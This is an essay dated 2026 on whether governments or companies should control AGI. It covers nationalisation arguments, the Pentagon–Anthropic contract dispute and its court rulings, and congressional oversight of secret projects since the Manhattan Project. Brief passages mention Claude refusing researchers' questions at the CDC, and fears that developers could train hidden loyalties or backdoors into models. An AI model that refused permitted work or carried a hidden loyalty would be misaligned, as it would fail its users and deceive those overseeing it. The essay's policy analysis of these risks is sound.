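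In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economist Noah Smith presents Thompson's case as partly about elections, and Thompson does remark that nobody elected Amodei. But Thompson's argument would still hold if a president no longer answered to the voters, since a dictator wouldn't tolerate a rival either, whereas Luckey's would not.

American elections also give the government legitimacy to act only on behalf of Americans. Bostrom points out that Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, and that everyone else would have no formal say in a nationalised project.

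A remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives unexpected but weak support to the case for government control. In March 2026, according to Futurism, he said that for a long time it had seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that he didn't know, and that it didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. He gave up nothing by saying this, since he didn't expect a government project to happen, and the remark doesn't show whether he thought a government would be safer or just more entitled to do the job.

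### Taking the companies from their owners

When Ackerman called for nationalisation at the end of October 2026, many readers thought he was proposing a bailout. Ackerman (2026) corrected them three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. A reader had told him that France paid industry huge sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s, but Ackerman thinks the owners should get nothing. He calls this a question of sovereignty and thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to take the companies.

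Much of Ackerman's evidence comes from the AI industry. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman also cites a bill that Anthropic drafted. By his account, it would let regulators step in only when a model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He finds it nihilistic that people who believe such things keep building the technology.

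These are good reasons to distrust the companies, but Ackerman's argument also requires that the government be a better holder. He complains that the industry is embedding itself in the national security state, but confiscation would embed it completely. The Defense Production Act also gives its powers to the president, and the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in 2026. Ackerman hopes that a resurgent American left will take up the cause, but whoever won the next election would inherit the models.

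The legal route is doubtful too. According to Bostrom, the act lets the president make companies disclose what they can do and put government orders first, sometimes at controlled prices. Those powers would let the government direct the companies to a large extent without owning them. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so a court would be unlikely to uphold seizing the companies without payment.

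*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) relies less on the character of the people in charge. (This is Nathan Sanders, not Senator Bernie Sanders.) The founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, started their labs because they feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI. Market incentives then turned both labs into the kind of company their founders had feared. This is a better argument than Ackerman's because it would hold even if every chief executive were honest. As the title indicates, though, it anticipates investors deserting the two companies. Anthropic's investors instead bought 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, above the expected price range, according to Goble's *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*.

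Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, thinks the public may come to support nationalising AI labs even without a market crash. Fortune (2026) quotes him warning other technology executives in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs. He blamed companies that lay off workers and credit AI to lift their share price. If he is right, nationalisation could come from anger about jobs, and those carrying it out might have given little thought to preventing abuse.

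### AI as industrialisation

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concedes more to supporters of government control than most defenders of private companies do. He agrees that it is crazy to entrust companies with superintelligence. But he thinks nobody is qualified to develop it, and that the companies' failings don't make the Pentagon or the White House qualified.

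Patel rejects the nuclear comparison because a nuclear bomb does one thing. He thinks AI is more like industrialisation, with thousands of uses in every part of the economy. If governments had reasoned about the Industrial Revolution as Thompson and Aschenbrenner reason about AI, they could have requisitioned any factory and ruined any manufacturer who objected. The Industrial Revolution also led to chemical weapons and aerial bombing, and free societies dealt with those by banning or regulating particular weapons. Patel would likewise ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuses, such as mass surveillance.

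Aschenbrenner had already considered part of this, writing that nuclear technology also had civilian uses and that private companies ran nuclear power stations after the government had built the bomb. Boeing used what it learned from making bombers to build the 707 airliner. He expects companies to sell civilian superintelligence in the same way once the most dangerous period is over. Both men therefore want the government to control the weapons and companies to sell the ordinary products, but they disagree about whether anyone can separate the two at the start.

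In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, why a company whose chief executive compares AI to nuclear weapons should be free to build AI, when American law doesn't let private companies build nuclear weapons. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. He said society has to decide which products may leave the factory, and the company should work with the government to keep the others in. Anthropic did this with the National Nuclear Security Administration, testing how much its models understood about nuclear technology.

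Clark's answer deals with what customers can get, but the people who run the factory can still use everything it makes. It is also hard to shut down one production line, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software faults is also good at finding faults to exploit. Another difference between industrialisation and AGI weakens Patel's argument. Factory owners needed workers, who could bargain for wages and political rights by striking, but an owner of AGI would need far fewer workers.

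Patel is more persuasive about why the state is dangerous. He thinks AI multiplies whatever assets and authority people already have, and the government starts with a monopoly on violence. He estimates that America has 100 million surveillance cameras. Having a cheap model look at one frame from each camera every ten seconds would cost about $315 per camera per year, or roughly $30 billion in all. If the price of a given level of AI keeps falling tenfold each year, the total would be $3 billion the next year and $300 million the year after. He adds that the government can already get much data from banks, phone companies and email providers without a warrant, but until now it hasn't had the staff to go through everything.

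But private control doesn't solve that problem, as Patel says. If the three leading labs refused to help with mass surveillance, a government could wait a year or so and use an open-source model good enough to describe camera footage. He concludes that only laws and norms against such surveillance can preserve a free society. His case for private companies therefore depends on voters and legislators being able to restrain the government, as does the case for a government project.

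He is wary even of regulation, because a government could use a vague term like "autonomy risk" to ban a model that refuses to help prosecute the president's enemies. He admits he doesn't know how to design rules that would help with the real dangers without giving officials this sort of power, and he says he changed his mind several times while writing.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes public ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He criticises Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of the big AI companies, and Trump officials' talks about taking shares in them. He argues that an economy discovers which ideas work through competition, whereas under nationalisation officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He also expects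 government control to threaten free speech. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Thierer may well be right that a nationalised industry would be less inventive, but it does not follow that it would be more dangerous, and someone who fears AGI might welcome a slower industry. He also thinks that every great technology provokes the same demands for central control, so his argument is strongest if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Ackerman and Aschenbrenner both deny that it will.

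### Bostrom's global shareholders

Bostrom's alternative is to leave AGI with companies and let the whole world buy shares in them. He calls this open global investment. It could involve several companies or just one, and he thinks the present arrangement is already fairly close to it. A complete version with a single American company would work roughly like this:

- Investors everywhere can buy shares, including foreign governments and even rivals such as China, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country.
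- Different classes of share carry one, ten or a thousand votes. Anyone can buy the one-vote shares, while the others might go to founders and to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.
- The American government can still block unsafe products or halt training, but it promises not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively.
- The company keeps some of its data centres abroad, so that no single government can seize everything.

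Bostrom also describes a technical safeguard against seizure. A group of foreign countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. Two-thirds of the group could shut the data centres down by withholding their messages, but no country could do so alone.

He expects property rights to hold up better than institutions invented for AGI, because property rights are old and familiar. Politicians and rich people who own shares would have a personal reason to oppose confiscation. A foreign government that expected to share in the profits would have less reason to race or to sabotage the company. He also thinks the company and the government would each have a kind of veto over the other, making it harder for a few people to acquire extreme power.

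Bostrom claims that the result would also be fairer than nationalisation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everybody has the same to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and foreigners had none, it would be about 0.96.

That comparison depends on the measure. Under the same assumptions, the best-placed 1% of humanity would hold about 24% of a national project. Bostrom reports that the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and he thinks shares are even more concentrated. His model would therefore include more people than a national project would, but leave more with those at the top. Votes could be more concentrated than money. If founders held 1% of the shares, each carrying a thousand votes, and every other share carried one vote, the founders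 would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread. At Anthropic, anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares, but the founders kept most of the votes on general matters.

Bostrom worries most about the assumption that the government will keep its promise not to seize the company. Defence contractors protect themselves from confiscation by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in politically important districts. An AGI company would have enormous profits and few employees, and the public might blame it for mass unemployment, so politicians would find it a tempting target. The company would need the promise most when the government was most tempted to break it. The foreign keys don't depend on a promise once they are in place, but a government that regarded AGI as vital to its defence would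 be unlikely to let other countries switch it off.

### Can customers leave?

Private control seems to protect the public in one way that government control can't, by letting people switch easily to another company. Patel says the Pentagon had no need to coerce Anthropic, because it could have signed a contract with any of half a dozen competitors. He also likes Amodei's idea that each company should write its own constitution, a document setting out its model's values, so that users can choose among them.

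This restrains a company only if its customers notice that something is wrong. They would probably notice higher prices or slanted answers, but they wouldn't notice a chief executive using a private copy of the model to plan a seizure of power. Rivals might notice more. Forethought expects competing labs to scrutinise each other's systems, and to publish safety research because it makes them look responsible.

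Competition can also make a company's restraint ineffective. Bostrom points out that if one company gives up profits by refusing to make something harmful, another may make it instead. This applies to government customers too, since an army that one lab turns away can go to another. The same freedom to switch companies that helps people whom a company treats badly also helps customers who were refused for good reasons.

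All of this requires rivals, and merging the Western labs would remove them. This is Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to a single project in their analysis for Forethought. The merged project would take over its competitors' chips and researchers, leaving few outsiders with the expertise to find a hidden loyalty in its models. As it grew closer to the government, it would also gain access to state resources unrelated to AI. A dissatisfied customer would have no other supplier, and the supplier would be hard to distinguish from the government, which the customer can't leave either.

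Hadshar and Davidson don't treat this as proof that several projects are better. They urge readers not to be very confident that a merger would be good, and they list ways their own doubts could be mistaken. Good security might be possible only in a single project, or regulation might fail to stop several labs from racing. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Somebody who thought the danger much greater might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a project that could more easily slow down. But Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would, because politicians who had created it to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

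Leaving AGI to companies doesn't guarantee competition either. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of labs, though Hadshar and Davidson note that two can survive if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train. A bigger risk is that the leader's AI speeds up its own research until nobody can catch up. To prevent that, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and to sell other labs the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. A government would have to impose those rules on an unwilling company. Competitive private control may therefore need a government that can restrain the leading lab but won't take it over.

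Patel says he disagrees with Aschenbrenner and Ben Thompson because he expects many competing companies at every stage of the AI supply chain. He agrees that if only one organisation could build the robot armies and the superhuman hackers, and its lead looked insurmountable, it shouldn't be a private company. Hadshar and Davidson's argument makes that conclusion worrying, because handing a monopoly to the government would leave no other organisation with comparable AI that could refuse the government anything. The single company Bostrom describes could still refuse, for as long as the government kept its promise not to seize it.

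## What did the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic show?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the US government, which then tried to penalize the company for refusing. The two sides were still in court in late November. The case is useful because each had to give evidence about what it could do to the other.

### The contract and the two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of what followed. Military users had agreed to a looser usage policy than ordinary customers, which let them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. That policy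 had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat those limits as a security risk at the time, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Defense One (2026) reported that they had 180 days to do it, and that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard the department applies to any use of force.

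Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the original two. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different kind of reason for each. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He thinks weapons that select and attack targets without a human may one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models aren't reliable enough. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, and says it didn't accept.

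He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that the law is out of date. Like Patel, he worries about data the government can get without a warrant, such as purchased records of people's movements, web browsing and associations. A promise to use Claude only lawfully wouldn't stop the government from using it to assemble these records into a picture of anybody's life, because much of that may be lawful.

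### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

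Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next day, at 3:47 p.m., President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

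### What the laws were written for

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to make factories fill military orders first. Nobody knows whether the government could have used it to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two limits. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were among its terms. The government could have replied that it was ordering a product Anthropic already made, and that a usage policy can't override a wartime statute. Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use the act, so no court had to decide.

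He used two other laws instead. The first, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global electronics industry left military networks open to attack. It covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The secretary can exclude a risky supplier from those systems, but must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and notify Congress. The law does not let him bar a supplier from other agencies, or order contractors to stop all dealings with it, as Hegseth's announcement did.

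The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also lets agencies exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts. Its definition of risk is wider. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that it covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a system, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate the system. Most of the later litigation centered on the phrase "any person."

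### Two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March, in California over the first law and in Washington over the second. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond before acting.

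The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that after delivering a model it can't alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

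Michael's fear of hidden biases and backdoors is close to Forethought's fear of secret loyalties, and it has some basis, because nobody can yet rule such things out by testing. But if the danger applies to every supplier, blacklisting one does little to reduce it.

The D.C. Circuit, in Washington, was more deferential, and in April it refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and read unclear wording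 in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority thought a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the 2018 law, like the older one, required malice.

The majority relied partly on two incidents. Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had allegedly said that a possible operation would breach its terms. Lin had examined what appear to be the same incidents and found little substance in them. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. In the second, the complaint was based on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the sanctions that the company had no objection to the operation.

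The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The Washington majority thought it was because Anthropic rejected a contract term, and Lin thought it was because Anthropic criticised the Pentagon in public. Lin's explanation fits the record better, since the Pentagon had tolerated the two limits for two years and nobody there called them a supply-chain risk until the argument reached the press. But the Washington ruling may matter more to other companies, because it lets officials shut a supplier out of the defence industry merely for keeping a restriction they find inconvenient. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

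In late November, the California judgment still barred the broader measures and the Washington designation remained in force. The government had asked the full D.C. Circuit to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

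### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and Altman promised to uphold the same principles that Anthropic had just lost its contracts over. In July OpenAI published a fuller statement, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the statement, OpenAI's Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions", which is on paper a longer list than Anthropic's.

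A company's summary of a contract doesn't reveal who decides what counts as surveillance. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater", though he apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). If OpenAI can enforce its limits, the Pentagon can evidently work with a supplier that sets them, and the Pentagon's case against Anthropic looks weak. If the Pentagon interprets the limits itself, they add little to "all lawful uses". Other companies seem to have asked for less. *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026) mentions OpenAI and xAI as offering looser terms than Anthropic did.

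### What a government can do to a company

- It can cancel contracts and refuse new ones. Agencies with no military role, including the Treasury and the housing finance regulator, dropped Claude within days of Trump's post.
- It can designate the company a risk, which also reaches contractors who build its product into what they sell to the government.
- It can try to compel supply under the Defense Production Act.
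- It can frighten the company's partners. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the sanctions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.
- It can slow down permits for data centres, withhold export licences, or open an antitrust case.

A future government might prefer to punish a company through permits or antitrust enforcement, which Lin's account of the dispute doesn't mention. Trump and Hegseth explained their motives on social media, which made it much easier for Lin to find retaliation. A regulator who delays an application for a power connection usually has some lawful reason, so a company would struggle to prove that the delay was a punishment.

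Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. It survived the dispute easily. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that its shares, which it had sold at $83, closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November, with the designation still in force. The next day Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk, and the shares fell back towards $83 before trading opened. The court's injunction had protected Anthropic from the worst of the sanctions, and most of its customers weren't in government. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have given in before a judge could help, since Lin's first order came almost four weeks after Trump's.

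### What a company can do to a government

- It can refuse terms, or decline to sell at all.
- It can withdraw a product the government already uses.
- It can train its model to refuse certain tasks.
- It can benefit from the government's dependence on its product.

Anthropic used the first of these and promised not to use the second. It offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost for as long as the transition took. According to Wiblin, its contract didn't let it cut off the Pentagon suddenly anyway.

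The military depended on Claude to some extent. Trump gave it six months to replace the model, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that it used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. In April, while the government's lawyers were defending the sanctions, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos, the company's cybersecurity model. This dependence gave Anthropic some protection, because officials who wanted Mythos had a reason not to ruin its maker, but it didn't restore the company's contract.

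Contractual limits turned out to be weak. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, so if officials had accepted the ban on mass surveillance and then ignored it, the company would probably have found out only through a leak. It could have demanded a way to monitor and stop forbidden uses, but that would have been the veto Hegseth accused it of wanting, and it seems no army would willingly give a supplier that power.

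Training a model to refuse avoids part of this problem, because the refusal keeps working after delivery without the company monitoring it. The Washington court treated the way Anthropic trained Claude as something that could constrain military operations even though the company had no access afterwards. With AGI, this may be the most important power a company has over a government. A government would also have good reason to worry about it, because a developer that can train in a refusal the army dislikes might also be able to train in a hidden loyalty.

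### Was it a veto?

The government's case is easy to understand in a military setting. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the institute's brief in support of the Pentagon. The brief takes the same position as Luckey on who should make military decisions, and adds that a supplier able to withhold or restrict critical technology creates a risk whether or not it means any harm. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. An officer under drone attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage limits, but if Michael remembered the meeting correctly, his alarm was understandable.

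Wiblin accepts that this is a reason to change suppliers. It is also a reason to keep Claude out of weapons that contractors build, since the Pentagon would otherwise get Anthropic's restrictions along with the weapon. Michael made this argument on CNBC, though he also complained there that Anthropic wouldn't let the military use Claude for battlefield management or weapons development, restrictions that go well beyond the two limits in the court record. But Hegseth's announcement stopped even a shipbuilder's accounts department from using Claude, and none of this is a reason to do that.

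Wiblin objects to the punishment partly because of the government's motives. He grants that AI may become powerful enough to justify heavy state intervention, as people who compare it to nuclear weapons argue. But officials with that fear would presumably have proposed rules for the whole industry and tried to keep AI researchers on their side. Instead, the government singled out one company over a contract. Wiblin also answers the investor Marc Andreessen, who had mocked people for wanting government control of AI until they got it. Someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets, Wiblin says, and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. He adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits, because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor. But the limits would bind a successor only if he couldn't cancel the contract, and Hegseth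 showed how quickly a secretary can do that.

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, defend Anthropic's right to refuse the Pentagon but call its stand "primarily posturing". They point out that the company had signed a $200 million defence deal and a partnership with Palantir, and that a reputation for conscience is valuable when users prefer the best model to its competitors only about six times in ten. They think buyer and seller should both be free to walk away, and they object only to the Pentagon's threats. They also note that the Pentagon already had dozens of open-weight models, so it could have managed even if every big company had refused.

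Sanders and Schneier, like Patel, therefore rely on the law rather than on any company's ethics. They say legislators should restrict mass surveillance or autonomous weapons if the public objects to them, and should strengthen the legal protections around government procurement. A law would bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself, at least while officials obeyed it.

### Why AGI might be different

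The Pentagon could treat Anthropic as replaceable because it nearly was. If a company that was years ahead refused the government, no other supplier could fill the gap, and the government would have a much stronger motive to use the Defense Production Act or take the company over. The dispute gives little idea of who would win, but it suggests that a government under that kind of pressure might not wait for Congress to write a new law, since Hegseth turned to two existing ones within a week.

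The courts worked, slowly and inconsistently, because federal employees carried out their orders. Claude wasn't running any of the agencies involved. The dispute also didn't test how either side would behave if it alone controlled a powerful system. Lin's order records no claim that the Pentagon had used Claude to spy on Americans. Anthropic's willingness to restrict a customer is poor evidence of how its executives would restrict themselves, and the litigation didn't require them to reveal what they do with their own best models.

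The administration also disliked Anthropic for reasons besides the contract, so another president might only have changed suppliers. People know about this case because Anthropic argued in public and then sued. A company that quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms would have left no court record, so outsiders can't tell how often that has happened.

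## Can voters, legislatures and courts check a government AGI project?

Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court because it was a separate company with its own money and lawyers. In a government AGI project, the director would work for the president, and so would most of the people who might want to refuse a presidential order. Voters, Congress and the courts would have to restrain the project from outside.

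### What voters would need to know

Elections restrain a government by removing officials who behave badly and by making the others afraid of removal. Both work only if voters can see what the government did, attribute it to someone on the ballot, and remove that person before the harm is irreversible.

The hardest step in checking a classified project is observing it. Voters might well learn that the government was building data centres and hiring researchers, but they wouldn't learn whose orders the model followed or who could use it without leaving logs, and freedom of information law exempts classified records.

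It would be hard to tell who was responsible, too. A project could start under one president and go wrong under the next, while a contractor trained the model and the armed forces decided how to use it, so everyone involved would have someone else to blame. A vote also covers all of a candidate's positions, so someone who is alarmed by the project but likes the president's tax policy can't express both opinions.

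Presidential elections may be too infrequent to check a government AGI project. Amodei pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models took only four years, the length of one presidential term, to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that a leading capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. The chance that a presidential election falls within a nine-month period is less than one in five (9 in 48), and if one did, voters still wouldn't know about the system. A second-term president also can't run again.

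Elections are a more useful check before the project is finished. Candidates can promise rules for it, and two years into a president's term voters can give his opponents control of the House or Senate. He would stay in office, but hostile committees could summon his officials and refuse them money. How well the committees used those powers would depend on what the officials told them.

### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

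Congress's main check on a secret programme is that officials can't lawfully spend money it hasn't appropriated, but the Manhattan Project shows how weak that check can be.

The Roosevelt administration first paid for the bomb with money that Congress had given to the Army Corps of Engineers and other accounts. By 1944 officials feared that Germany was ahead, and they needed more money. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes how they persuaded congressional leaders to hide $800 million in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Seven or eight legislators knew what it was for. One senator was invited to the secret meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. Edmondson searched the records of the debates in both chambers and found no one asking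 about that line.

By February 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people, some of whom were talking to their representatives. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, had to keep Congress calm. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) reported that he had just asked a House subcommittee to let him move other War Department money into the "expediting production" account. He told its members the total cost so far and declined to answer several other questions, and they raised no objection.

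Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan who paid for his own trips to inspect military sites, was harder to put off. Patterson had talked him out of a visit, but a year later Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson replied that he didn't know what the project was himself, and told Engel that it had been indiscreet to dictate a letter about it to a stenographer. Patterson advised his superior to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". Engel eventually saw the Oak Ridge plant, after two presidents had approved the trip.

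Harry Truman was better placed than Engel but learned less. As a senator he chaired a committee on waste in defence spending, which in June 1943 began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, for one of the project's plants. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. He still had not been told about the project when he became vice president, and the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders* dates his first news of it to 13 April 1945, the day after Roosevelt's death. On 24 April, Stimson (1945), in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, asked for a talk about "a highly secret matter", and he and the project's commander gave the new president a full briefing the next day. For nearly two weeks as president,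 Truman had known only what his subordinates had told him about the most important weapon of the war, which was less than Stalin knew from spies inside the project.

The public learned of the Manhattan Project when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and Congress then acted fairly quickly. It rejected a first bill, which the army had helped to draft, because the bill gave the military too much power, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains. A replacement passed the Senate on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The act transferred authority over atomic energy from the army to a five-member civilian commission, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

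That was a quick fix by the standards of legislation, but it started only because the government had used the bomb and announced it. By then the programme had run for three years and, according to Prologue Magazine, cost some $2 billion, and two cities were in ruins. An AGI project might never become public in this way, because a president using it to watch his opponents would have no reason to announce it.

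One historian in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* thinks it would be impossible to hide as much from Congress now as the Manhattan Project did. Edmondson is less sure, because senior members of the intelligence and armed services committees tend to keep secrets, and some CIA activities still don't appear in the published budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures about the project, yet nearly all of Congress remained unaware of it.

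Data centres and electricity bills would probably reveal that an AGI project existed. But Engel knew that Oak Ridge existed without knowing what it was for, and a legislator who toured an AGI data centre would learn even less by looking. Engel was also looking for waste, and an AGI project could be dangerous without wasting money.

### Inspectors and a board with legal powers

Congress has better oversight tools than it had in 1945. Since 1978 federal agencies have had inspectors general, who can read agency records, issue subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers. The Government Accountability Office also audits public spending. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that if the federal government took over AGI development, the Pentagon's inspector general might already have jurisdiction. That office reports its findings to Congress twice a year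 and then to the public, with the secret parts removed. She doubts that it or the Government Accountability Office has the expertise to judge an AI project, so she suggests a special inspector general like the one who monitored the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

Her most ambitious proposal is a civilian board of technical experts that Congress would empower by statute. The board could forbid the project to start a large training run or to begin using a new model internally. Researchers would have to present evidence that each step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. The board would be much stronger than the committee that advised Truman on the bomb, and stronger than the present safety board for nuclear weapons plants, whose recommendations the energy department can reject.

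But the board would rule only on technical safety. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves decisions about strategic use to others and treats the concentration of power as outside her scope. The board could therefore stop a model that might escape its operators' control, but not a controllable model that a president was using against his opponents. She lists an internal coup among the crises to plan for, but her suggested responses, an emergency shutdown or military intervention, assume that the military isn't part of the plot.

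Inspectors general are vulnerable because the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

### Seven years of phone records

Federal judges are much harder to remove. But a court can't act until somebody brings it a case, and secrecy makes that difficult. A plaintiff needs standing, which means showing that the government's conduct harms him in particular. In February 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to a surveillance law. The lawyers, journalists and others who sued lacked standing because they couldn't show that the government was intercepting their communications, and the government hadn't told them whether it was.

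Even if a plaintiff has standing, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, after three widows sued over a bomber crash that had killed their husbands. The Court let the air force withhold the accident report without reading it first. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about secret equipment. Judges also tend to defer to officials on security, as the Washington court did when it asked only whether Hegseth's view of Anthropic was reasonable.

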